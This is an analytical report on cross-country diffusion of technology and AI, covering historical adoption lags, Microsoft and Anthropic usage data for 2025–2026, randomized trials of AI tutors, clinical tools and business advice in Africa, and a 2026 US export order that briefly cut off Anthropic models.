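The cotton industry shows that the arrival of a technology may achieve little by itself. Britain opened its first modern spinning mill in 1771. According to *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (Clark 1987), France had one by 1778, the United States by 1791, Russia by 1793 and India by 1817. The machines spread this fast even though Britain banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1825 and banned most machinery exports until 1842.

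By 1910, wages in Chinese mills were about a ninth of those in England. Chinese owners could buy English machines, and Clark calculated that they should have been able to turn cotton into cloth for about half the English cost. But in 1911 Britain still had 40% of the world's factory spindles and 81% of net exports of cotton yarn and cloth.

Clark's explanation is that each worker in low-wage countries looked after far fewer machines. The table combines spindles and looms, in units equal to one loom.

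| Country | Weekly wage | Machines per worker | Yarn per spindle per hour (ounces) | Cost if workers were equally efficient (England = 1) | Cost at actual efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | $5.00 | 2.04 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Japan | $0.80 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| India | $0.78 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| China | $0.54 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

In New England, each worker looked after about six times as many machines as in China. Machines in Japan, India and China produced no more per hour than English ones, so mills there did not get the extra output that could have justified hiring more people per machine when labor was cheap. Clark calculates that even a 15% gain in output per machine would have explained only about a seventh of the extra workers in Chinese mills. The corrected costs also fit the pattern of trade, since Japan, India and China were the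 only low-wage countries that competed with Britain in open markets.

Clark rules out differences in technology, management and training, and attributes the gap to local culture. This explanation is much less convincing than the measurements. Clark and Feenstra acknowledge that other economists blame poor management, but they found that poor countries also ran railways less efficiently, even when Western experts were in charge. That makes management a less likely cause, but it doesn't establish that culture is the cause.

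A superintelligent system that ran the machines itself would make differences in worker efficiency irrelevant, whatever their cause, but it would also remove the advantage of low wages. Mills and coal were more expensive in India than in England. Clark's figures imply that if neither country's mills had needed workers, costs in India would have been about 35% higher than in England, instead of 9% lower. India's mills might have lost their customers even as they became more productive.

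### The two Koreas

Korea's division helps separate the effects of institutions from those of culture and geography. Korea had been one country with one language for centuries when the Soviet Union and the United States divided it in 1945. Most of its heavy industry and hydroelectric power was in the north. South Korea's central bank estimates that income per person in the North was about a thirtieth of that in the South in 2023. If the two had started equal in 1945, income per person would have had to grow about 4.4 percentage points a year faster in the South to reach that ratio.

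Neither an old cultural difference nor ignorance of modern technology can plausibly explain the income gap between North and South Korea. North Korea's government can build nuclear weapons, but it restricts private business, foreign trade and its citizens' contact with the outside world. But "institutions" is a broad label, and the two countries also differed in other ways. The South received large amounts of American aid, while the North spent heavily on its army and later faced sanctions. The comparison also doesn't show that growth requires democracy, since much of the South's boom took place under a dictatorship.

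South Korea's rise also counts against the idea that culture permanently fixes a country's economic position. In Clark and Feenstra's data, Korea was 1.5 times as rich as India in 1910, and the Philippines was 2.4 times as rich. By 1990, South Korea was 5.3 times as rich as India, and the Philippines was 1.3 times as rich.

North Korea's gap with richer countries is one of those that someone maintains. Better technology abroad has not ended the country's isolation in almost 80 years. A superintelligent adviser could presumably tell its rulers how to make the country richer, but they may already know that opening the economy would help and fear losing power if they opened it.

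### Electricity

The first public power stations opened in London and New York in 1882. In 2023, about 670 million people still had no electricity at home, roughly 85% of them in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the World Bank and other agencies that track access. Adoption lags can miss this kind of delay because they measure how long a technology takes to reach a country, and most people there may wait generations longer to get it.

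Gaps in access to electricity can persist even if nobody wants them to. Engineers have known how to build a power grid for over a century, so lack of knowledge can't be the main obstacle to closing these gaps. A line to a remote village is expensive, and the households there may buy too little power to pay for it. Governments often keep electricity prices below cost, which leaves power companies with little money or reason to connect more customers.

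Places that lack infrastructure can sometimes adopt a technology that needs less of it, as places with few landlines did with mobile phones. Solar panels and batteries can power a village that has no grid, and AI might make them much cheaper. But a factory or data center needs far more power, and someone still has to pay for the equipment before it produces anything.

### How far the record applies to AI

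If Comin and Mestieri's trends continued, a technology invented in 2030 would reach non-Western countries only about a year after it reached the West. But those countries' intensity of use relative to the West would be about a fifth lower than it is for the internet. This is a crude extrapolation from past inventions, the latest from 1983. It supports the view that access to AI will spread quickly, but not that productive use will.

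Probably the strongest reason to expect AI to spread differently is that, unlike a loom or a telephone, it can supply much of the know-how people need to use it. AI could therefore break the trend in intensity of use. If Comin and Mestieri's suggestion about know-how is right, the effect could be very large, since differences in intensity account for the income divergence of the twentieth century.

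The suggestion about know-how is still a conjecture, and other obstacles would produce the same low curves. Harvesters and cars have two of the lowest intensities in the data. Harvesters save labor, which is cheap in poor countries, and cars need roads. Both problems would also affect robots, and better advice alone would solve neither.

AI may also offer a much larger reward for early adoption than tractors or telephones did. As Latham-Proença notes, a larger reward helps only where weak incentives are the obstacle to adoption, and local conditions can reduce the reward. For example, a Chinese cotton mill in 1910 should have returned about 22% a year, compared with 8% in England, but Clark's correction for worker efficiency lowers the Chinese figure to 15.5%.

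The past lags therefore probably overstate how long superintelligence would take to supply skills and management, and are probably a more reliable guide for power grids, roads and finance. They are least useful for predicting political delays, since a government can block a technology for as long as it stays in power.

Also, no frontier in the record has grown as fast as the models of full automation assume. The fastest sustained catch-up growth, in East Asia, was about 10% a year. If the frontier grew at 18%, a follower would have to automate its own economy to keep up, because even if it matched East Asia's performance, the ratio of frontier income to its own would double about every nine years.

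## Measured use of AI across countries, 2025 to 2026

Comparable figures on generative AI use across countries go back only to 2025, whereas Comin and Mestieri had two centuries of data on how older technologies spread. Microsoft publishes the broadest series, which now has estimates for four periods of the share of working-age people who use generative AI. The latest edition appeared on September 21, 2026 and covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026).

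| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The last row uses figures from a Thai news report on that edition, RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026).

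### A widening difference and a steady ratio

Microsoft describes AI adoption as growing more than twice as fast in the North as in the South in early 2026. That is true in percentage points, since the North gained 2.8 and the South 1.3. Relative to their starting levels, the North grew by 11% and the South by 9%. In the next quarter, the South grew slightly faster in relative terms, by 5.2% against 4.7%, but the gap in percentage points still widened.

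At its recent pace, the South would reach the North's present level in three to five years. It would take three years if its share of users kept growing by the same percentage each year, and five if it kept gaining the same number of percentage points.

The difference would also widen at first if the South were following the North's path a few years later. Suppose both groups follow the same S-shaped curve, with the number of users per non-user rising by 28% a year, and the South is three years behind. Starting from today's level in the North, the difference would grow from about 13 percentage points to 18.5 after five years. It would then shrink to 13 points after ten years and to under six after fifteen, even though the South remained three years behind.

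The South has done slightly worse than this, with its number of users per non-user rising by about 25% a year, compared with 32% in the North. But four observations over little more than a year are too few to show whether that difference will last. The data so far are about equally consistent with the gap closing in the 2030s and with use in the South levelling off below the North's.

### How Microsoft estimates the number of users

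No company can see everyone's use of AI, so Microsoft extrapolates from computers that run Windows. Misra, Wang and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, describe the method. They start with anonymized records from Windows users who agree to share them, and drop anyone with less than 90 minutes of use in a month. They then count how many of the rest visit sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Microsoft's own Copilot. The estimate for a country is roughly

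share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × adjustment for phones

For the second term, Misra and colleagues estimate how many computers and tablets a country has per working-age person, then rescale so that the least-equipped country scores 0.1 and one near the top scores 1. For the third, they assume people divide their AI use between phones and computers in the same proportion as their general web traffic. Finally, they subtract an estimate of the people who use AI on both kinds of device.

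These adjustments can change the estimates substantially. Suppose 30% of computer users visit AI sites in both a rich country and a poor one. The rich country scores 1 for computers and has equal phone and computer traffic, so its estimate is 30% plus 30%, minus an overlap of 9%, or 51%. The poor country scores 0.3 and has twice as much phone traffic as computer traffic, so its estimate is 9% plus 18%, minus an overlap of about 2%, or 25%.

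Computer users in the two countries are equally likely to use AI, but one country's estimate is twice the other's. That gap may be real, since people without a device can't use AI. But if people in the poor country favored phones for AI twice as strongly as they do for the rest of the web, its true share would be about 42%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions about phones are hard to validate. The uncertainty is greatest in poor countries, where most people online have a phone but no computer.

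Where few users agree to share data, as in parts of Europe, Microsoft blends the country's figure with the global average. A country whose users agree half as often as the average gets an estimate halfway between its own figure and the world's. If people in a rich country use AI heavily, blending lowers the country's estimate and makes its measured gap with poorer countries too small.

The poorest countries often have no figure of their own. Microsoft gives Ethiopia, Tanzania, Uganda, Sudan and four of their neighbors the same regional estimate because it has too little data on each. Microsoft's estimates therefore can't show whether Ethiopia is catching up with Uganda, or whether either is falling behind Kenya.

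These problems affect trends less than levels. If the adjustments for computers and phones stay the same, an error in them affects every period alike, so there is stronger evidence that the ratio is steady than there is for its size.

### Electricity, internet, skills and use

Microsoft treats AI use as the last stage of a funnel. People need electricity before they can get online, and they need an internet connection and basic digital skills before they can make much use of a chatbot. Microsoft reports the share of people in the Global North and Global South who reach each stage, so readers can see where the gap arises.

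| Stage | Global North | Global South | Ratio | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | 1.10 | 17% |
| Are online, among those with electricity | 91.8% | 73.9% | 1.24 | 38% |
| Have digital skills, among those online | 77.8% | 73.4% | 1.06 | 10% |
| Use AI, among those with skills | 39.2% | 32.0% | 1.23 | 35% |

The four ratios multiply to 1.79, the ratio in AI use for the first quarter of 2026. The last column divides this gap among the four ratios on a logarithmic scale. Electricity and internet access account for a little over half of the gap. About a third remains among people who have electricity, a connection and the basic skills. They may lack a reason to use AI, a good model in their language, or the money for a subscription.

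This breakdown is approximate because the figures come from different organizations and years, and Microsoft's adjusted estimate of AI use already reflects some of the difference in access. Still, it suggests that connecting everyone would narrow the gap without closing it. If the South had the North's electricity, internet access and digital skills but kept its own rate of use among skilled people, about 22% of its population would use AI, compared with 27.5% in the North.

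Misra and colleagues are more hopeful about people who are already online. Among the 111 economies for which they had separate estimates, the 15 with the lowest internet access had an average of 23% of their online population using AI, compared with 20% in the others. In Zambia, 12% of all working-age people use AI, compared with 34% of those online. In Pakistan, the shares are 10% and 33%.

This suggests that demand for AI in poor countries is high, but probably lower than it appears. When only about a third of a country's people are online, they are likely to be younger, richer and more urban than everyone else. The next third to get online may be less interested in AI or less able to use it. The minimum score of 0.1 for computers could also inflate the estimates for countries that have hardly any.

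### Where use has grown fastest

South Korea and the United States had almost the same share of users in the first half of 2025, at 25.9% and 26.3%. A year later, South Korea had reached 40.6% and the United States 33.0%, according to IT之家. Both countries are rich and well connected, so something else must explain why South Korea's share grew faster.

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) gives several possible reasons for the growth of AI use in South Korea. One is that the models became much better at Korean. On South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. The government also set up a national AI committee and brought AI into schools and public services. In April 2025, a craze for ChatGPT images in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, led many Koreans to try the product for the first time. All of this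 happened within a few months, so the figures don't show how much of the growth came from better Korean and how much from the Ghibli craze.

Japan's experience gives some support to the language explanation. On a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3.5 scored 20 percentage points lower in Japanese than in English, while GPT-4o scored nine points lower. On a harder test, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. Japan's share of users grew by 34% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. Japanese developers uploaded 129% more code changes to GitHub than a year earlier, compared with 78% more worldwide.

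If language was holding back AI use, better models could remove that obstacle in poorer regions without new power lines. But there is far more written Korean and Japanese than Hausa or Quechua to train a model on, and Microsoft notes that Korean isn't a language with scarce data.

Poorer countries are among the fastest growers by some measures but not others. In the second half of 2025, the ten countries that gained the most percentage points were all high-income economies. Ranked by percentage growth since the first half of 2025, the top fifteen in early 2026 included Laos, Vietnam, Cambodia, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, whose user shares each rose by at least 24%. None of the fifteen was in sub-Saharan Africa. So part of the developing world is gaining on the North in relative terms, though an average for the whole South does not show this.

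### Income and use

Richer countries use AI more. In Microsoft's data, Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between countries' income per person and the share of their people who use AI, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. Some of this correlation comes from the method, because the estimate multiplies by the number of computers and richer countries have more of them. The relationship also flattens among high-income countries, in most of which between 25% and 45% of people use AI.

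Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks use of the company's model, Claude, shows a strong link with income too. In the January 2026 edition, countries with 1% higher income per person used Claude about 0.7% more per person. If that relationship holds across the whole range, a country with ten times the income per person of another uses Claude about five times as much per person, since 10^0.7 is about 5.

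Microsoft's estimates show much smaller gaps. American income per person is about 7.5 times India's after adjusting for prices, so the relationship Anthropic found between income and use would imply about four times as much use per person in the United States. Microsoft estimates 1.8 times as many users relative to population. Microsoft counts people, so an Indian who asks a free chatbot two questions a week counts the same as an American who works with one all day. Anthropic measures how much people use one product, which is especially popular with programmers. Although the two series measure different things, the comparison fits the pattern in older technologies, where poor countries lag further behind in intensity of use than in access.

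Anthropic also found that American states were on course to reach equal use per person within two to five years, while the gaps between countries were neither narrowing nor widening. The result for countries agrees with Microsoft's nearly constant ratio.

Mississippi has lower incomes than Massachusetts, but the two states share a currency, a main language, federal law and much the same electricity supply. AI seems to spread quickly where places share these things. This supports both the view that AI spreads fast without barriers and the view that the barriers between countries are what matters. However, the projection of two to five years is an extrapolation from early trends, and the last few states may take much longer.

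The economist Ilan Strauss objects that the link between income and AI use largely disappears among middle-income countries. If so, the worldwide correlation mostly reflects the difference between rich and poor countries, and is weak evidence of what would happen as a middle-income country grew richer.

As a rough check, the table shows Microsoft's estimates for five middle-income countries in the first half of 2025, with approximate income per person in 2024 at market exchange rates. Thailand's figure is calculated backward from its later growth.

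| Country | Income per person | Share who use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | $7,300 | 9% |
| Jordan | $4,600 | 25% |
| India | $2,700 | 14% |
| Pakistan | $1,500 | 10% |
| Zambia | $1,200 | 12% |

Thailand is the richest of the five and has the fewest users. The rank correlation between income and use is about −0.1, which is practically zero. Jordan's share had risen to 27.0% by the second half of 2025, almost the same as Finland's 27.3%, although Finland is more than ten times as rich.

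This is consistent with Strauss's criticism but is far from a proper test of it. The evidence covers only five countries, all drawn from Microsoft's publications, which often discuss countries because they are unusual. Correlations also tend to weaken over a narrower range of incomes, because errors in the estimates matter more. An error of a few points could reverse the order of Thailand, Pakistan and Zambia but would hardly affect a comparison between Zambia and Norway.

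Still, Jordan's position is hard to explain by measurement error alone. It suggests that a country doesn't have to become rich before many of its people use AI. Once most people are online, policy, language and a young population may matter more than income. This makes lasting gaps in access less likely for middle-income countries. We can infer little from it about the poorest countries, where many people have no internet connection.

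### Chinese use and Chinese models

Microsoft's estimate for China is probably too low. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) repeats Microsoft's warning that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Anthropic's figures can't make up for the missing data on China, because the company doesn't offer Claude there.

The error in Microsoft's estimate for China could be large enough to change the overall gap between North and South. China is usually counted in the Global South and has roughly a quarter of the South's working-age population. If 30% of working-age Chinese people used AI in early 2026, rather than the 16.4% Microsoft estimates, the figure for the South would rise from 15.4% to about 18.5%, and the ratio between North and South would fall from 1.79 to about 1.5. The gap between the North and Africa or South Asia would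 not change.

The models people use also differ by region. Microsoft estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China in 2025, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. In Africa, people used it two to four times as much as in other regions. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, its model is open-weight, and Chinese firms such as Huawei promoted it in African markets.

DeepSeek's spread is evidence that one country's companies can't easily keep a region from using AI if another country's companies want to supply it. But two countries with the same share of users may therefore depend on different suppliers and have models of different quality. Microsoft counts a user of an old free model the same as a user of the most capable paid one. If the best models pulled far ahead of the free ones, the gap in what people could do with AI would widen even if the number of users stayed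 the same.

### What a count of users misses

Use is a poor guide to what AI adds to an economy because, as the World Bank stresses, some countries get much more out of access to AI than others do. A farmer who asks a chatbot about a crop disease may gain more from one question than a student gains from a hundred, but these series don't measure either benefit.

The number of AI users also becomes less informative as AI starts to work without a person at the keyboard. A programmer who runs fifty agents is still one user, and an automated factory might have none. Microsoft reports that AI agents were associated with about 83,000 proposed code changes on GitHub in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026, a 28-fold increase. The share of the world's people who use AI grew by less than a fifth over roughly the same period.

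Superintelligence would probably remove some of the obstacles that keep people from using AI today. People could talk to it in their own language, so they would need almost no digital skills, and it would be useful enough that nearly everyone with access would want it. That would eliminate the last two stages of the gap in the funnel and leave the differences in electricity and internet access. At present levels of access, about 90% of people in the North and 66% in the South would then use AI, and the ratio of North to South would fall from 1.79 to 1.37. Cheaper solar panels and satellite connections could reduce it further.

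Incomes could diverge while the gap in AI use narrows. On the S-curve described earlier, the difference in the share of users would fall to about five percentage points after fifteen years. If Latham-Proença's central case began at the same time, a ten-year delay in automation would by then leave an economy's income 2.7 times lower than it would otherwise be, and the income gap would still be growing.

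## Field trials of AI in poorer countries

Randomized trials can show whether AI helps its users, which user counts can't. They give an AI system to a random group of people and compare them with a similar group who go without it. Several trials in Africa test whether AI can stand in for scarce experts, which could help poorer countries catch up. AI tutors have produced the clearest gains so far, while the results for clinical assistants and business advice are much weaker.

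### Tutoring in Sierra Leone and Nigeria

In late 2025, Google and its partner Fab AI tested a tutoring mode of Gemini in 12 government-supported schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. According to *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), the trial enrolled 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. Half of the classes, chosen at random, used Gemini in two of their four weekly math lessons for eight weeks, with each pair of students sharing a tablet or computer. The other classes had their usual lessons. Teachers in both groups had the same one-day training.

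Students in the Gemini classes ended up 0.26 standard deviations ahead of those in the control classes, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. *Teaching with Gemini* equates this gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of normal progress in poorer countries, but that figure is high partly because students there usually learn little in a year. In the control classes, average scores hardly changed during the trial. The 0.26 estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49.

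The average hides large differences between students. The table gives the gains that the trial's estimates imply for different groups.

| Group | Gain from Gemini (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Started one standard deviation below average | 0.06 |
| Started at the average | 0.25 |
| Started one standard deviation above average | 0.45 |
| Grade 7 | −0.08 |
| Grade 8 | 0.35 |

Weaker students gained almost nothing, and Grade 7 classes did slightly worse with Gemini than without it. Only 16 classes were in Grade 7, so chance may explain part of the difference between grades.

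De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, tested Microsoft's Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, as an English tutor in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. They held a lottery among 1,328 student volunteers, most of them about 15 years old, for places in twelve 90-minute after-school sessions over six weeks. In the sessions, students worked in pairs with Copilot while teachers guided them. Students who lost the lottery had only their normal classes.

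The winners scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and 0.24 higher on the English part alone. They also scored 0.21 higher on the schools' own English exam. That is probably the most persuasive result, because the exam covered the whole year's work and the schools ran it independently of the trial.

The winners had up to 18 extra hours of supervised English practice, so the trial can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of more teaching. About 36% of the winners and 50% of the losers never took the final test, though the effect stayed positive when De Simone and colleagues adjusted for this. Without the largest school, which had a third of the students, the effect falls by half, to 0.16. San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the code behind *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* for the World Bank and reproduced every result, which makes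 calculation errors unlikely but doesn't address these problems.

An earlier study in Ghana, *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024), also gave students extra teaching, through a free math tutor on WhatsApp that they used for an hour a week. According to De Simone and colleagues, these students gained 0.36 standard deviations more than students without the tutor. The trial in Sierra Leone provides better evidence about AI itself, because Gemini took up part of the normal lessons instead of adding to them.

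AI tutors can also set students back. De Simone and colleagues cite a 2024 study in Türkiye by Bastani and colleagues, which covered only four sessions. It found that AI can improve math results but can harm learning in the long term if students depend on it instead of using it as a tutor. Results were better when the AI had prompts designed to protect learning.

### Clinical assistants in Kenya and Nigeria

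Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi, where patients usually see a clinical officer with a three-year diploma instead of a doctor. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit and gives a green, yellow or red signal. Only a red signal interrupts the officer, who must read a warning before continuing. In a report carried by Michigan Public (2026), a clinician named Njeri says the tool helped her catch a child's illness she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

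*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 of these clinics. Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians. Independent physicians then rated the notes from a sample of visits, without knowing which clinicians had used it. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. The published figures imply that about 57% of visits without AI had a treatment error, compared with 49% of visits with it.

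When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

A later trial looked mainly at patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. They followed about 9,300 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, they estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, but the plausible range runs from 13 fewer to one more. The tool cost about four cents per patient, less than the 15 cents that clinics in the AI group saved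 on antibiotics.

In both Kenyan studies, physicians who read the notes preferred the care clinicians gave with AI. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kano, Nigeria, which suggests that such ratings can be misleading. Community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each and revised it after reading AI feedback. A physician then examined and treated each patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

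The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and after 95% of visits they said AI had helped them provide better care. But the physicians who had seen the patients noticed little improvement. They found errors in 64% of the original plans, and AI feedback lowered that share by about one percentage point, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Assessments by academic physicians who read the records of 59 of these patients were much more favorable, and implied that AI feedback reduced the share of plans with errors by 16 percentage points. These physicians had more training than the clinic physicians, so they may have recognized benefits that the others missed, particularly for patients with high blood pressure. But they had never met the patients, and AI may improve records more than it improves care.

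The AI model in Kano received only what the health worker had noticed and written down. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. They also cite a large earlier trial by Okeke, in which sending one more physician to a public clinic in Nigeria improved both care and patients' health, a result that none of the AI trials has yet matched.

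### Business advice in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. A randomly chosen half could ask for advice on WhatsApp from a version of GPT-4 set up to act as a Kenyan business adviser. The experiment was an early one, and today's models are far more capable.

On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenues and profits. But owners who had been doing well before the experiment did about 15% better with it, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. If a strong business had earned twice as much as a weak one, it would earn 2.5 times as much after these changes.

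The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but Otis and colleagues found that the groups differed in which advice they chose to follow and how they carried it out. In a later article, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), Otis and colleagues explain that the weaker owners followed generic or misleading suggestions because they lacked the judgment to filter them out.

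### Staff, equipment and judgment

In the more successful trials, someone made sure people used the AI. Teachers in Sierra Leone chose the topic, wrote the opening prompts and walked around the room helping pairs of students who got stuck. About 69% of students in the Gemini classes used it for the full 12 hours Google had asked for. Google had expected a far smaller share, because voluntary use of new educational tools often stays around 5%.

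Penda's results also depended on staff support. In the first month, when clinicians had some training but no coaching, treatment errors fell by about 4%, which was not statistically significant. Penda then appointed experienced colleagues as coaches and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to about 20%. The 13% reduction in treatment errors comes from this later period.

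In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, Penda added no incentives to use the tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the responses behind red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet clinicians fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of cases. In Kano, the advice was less reliable. Recommendations were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's tests and prescriptions as towards them, and health workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones. So a human check on AI can fail by rejecting good advice or by accepting bad advice.

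All of these projects also depended on equipment that many poor places lack. De Simone and colleagues chose schools that already had computer labs, and even there power cuts and internet failures were common. In Sierra Leone, a monitor at each school charged the tablets and fixed technical problems, but teachers still complained about the internet and electricity. Penda had used electronic records since 2017. These trials therefore provide little evidence about schools and clinics without reliable power.

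The user's existing skills mattered too. Eleven teachers in Sierra Leone said that poor reading and writing made Gemini harder to use, but students' starting math scores predicted how much they gained, and their starting reading scores didn't. In Nigeria, students from richer families gained more, perhaps because some of the poorer ones had hardly used a computer before.

Better AI could remove some of these obstacles. One teacher in Sierra Leone described Gemini explaining the laws of indices in Krio, the country's common language. A system that speaks well would help students who can't read. A superintelligent system could question patients itself, instead of relying on a health worker to notice the right symptoms and judge its advice, but it would still need a charged tablet, a laboratory and a supply of medicine.

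### Unequal gains within a country

Unequal gains within a country don't by themselves prevent it from catching up, because catching up depends on average income. Math scores in Sierra Leone rose on average even though weaker students gained little. If a country lacks a few thousand engineers, it might even benefit most from gains among its best students. The business trial counts more against the catch-up argument, since the average gain there was about zero.

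The pattern would be more worrying if it also held between countries, because countries that already have more skilled people could gain more from AI, widening the gap even while everyone improved. But comparing students in one district is weak evidence about differences between countries. A strong student in Port Loko may still be far behind an average student in Britain, and a country with good schools may have less to gain from another tutor.

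How much AI helps also depends on which skills are in short supply. A health system needs competent staff in thousands of clinics, and its patients can't benefit much from a tool that helps only the best staff. AI that needs an expert to check its advice doesn't really replace the missing expert. This may change as models become more reliable, but there is little sign in these trials that the models tested had reached that point.

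### From a trial to a national economy

Even a large improvement in schooling would take decades to have its full effect on national income. Suppose AI tutors made every new worker 10% more productive, and people worked for 45 years. Ten years after the first tutored students started work, tutored workers would make up about 22% of the workforce, and output would be only about 2% higher. By comparison, a fully automated frontier economy in Latham-Proença's model doubles its output about every four years. If machines were doing most of the work, better schooling might also matter less for income than owning the machines.

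The effects could shrink as a program grew. A ministry would have to find teachers, devices and technical staff for every school, not twelve. De Simone and colleagues estimate that a full school year of tutoring could raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations, but they assume that later sessions would help as much as those in a six-week pilot. Some of the extra revenue in the Kenyan business trial may have been taken from competitors who didn't have the adviser, and that part of the gain would disappear once everyone had one.

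The trials also compare people within the same country, so they can't show whether the gap between countries is shrinking. If AI raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations in both Sierra Leone and Britain, the gap would stay the same. Google has tested an AI tutor in Britain, but with a different comparison group, students who chatted with a human tutor. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes the trial, which involved 165 students at five schools and had expert human tutors check every message from the AI. Students with the AI tutor did at least as well as the comparison group.

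That suggests rich countries could also provide more tutoring at lower cost, though their students already have better alternatives. To measure the effect on the gap, researchers would have to test the same tool in rich and poor countries at the same time, comparing it with students' usual schooling in each. Google is running trials of Gemini's tutoring mode in several countries, which could allow such a comparison if some of those countries are rich.

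## Cases of governments and companies withholding or refusing AI

Most of the AI tools in these African trials ran on American models. If OpenAI stopped serving Kenya, by choice or on the American government's orders, Penda's clinicians would lose their assistant the same day. Governments and companies have withheld AI from entire countries, and some governments block their own citizens from using foreign AI. A few of these exclusions ended within weeks, while others have lasted for years.

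### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials feared that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and carry out cyberattacks. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the general public and offered Mythos 5 only to selected organizations.

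The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that other companies' public models could also do the things that had worried the government.

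The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a license for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and had said in three earlier opinions that using software over the internet wasn't an export. The letter relied partly on rules about military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, but it required a license for every foreigner in the world. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

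Much of the harm fell on US allies. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, as SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports. A European Commission spokesperson said that such measures shouldn't discriminate against partners, and two French politicians urged Europeans to back their own companies, such as Mistral AI. Some early testers, including the American firms Dragos and Cisco, kept access to a preview version of Mythos. But the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026).

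The order lasted 18 days. On June 26 the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), officials had told Anthropic the restrictions would end once it addressed their security concerns. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company promised to let federal authorities test future models before release. Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved organizations, though ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* notes that Anthropic was working with the government to add more.

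The order probably ended quickly in part because Anthropic couldn't apply it only to foreigners. It took away an American company's best product and cut off American customers, so people with influence in Washington had reason to want it lifted. If AI companies verified every user's nationality, a government could cut off foreigners without most Americans noticing, and a similar order might last much longer.

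### Selected users and supported countries

Companies also hold back models. Anthropic gave the preview of Mythos only to selected organizations, about 200 of them by June 2026. In late June, OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners because the government had asked it to (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI called this a short-term step and expected a broader release within weeks.

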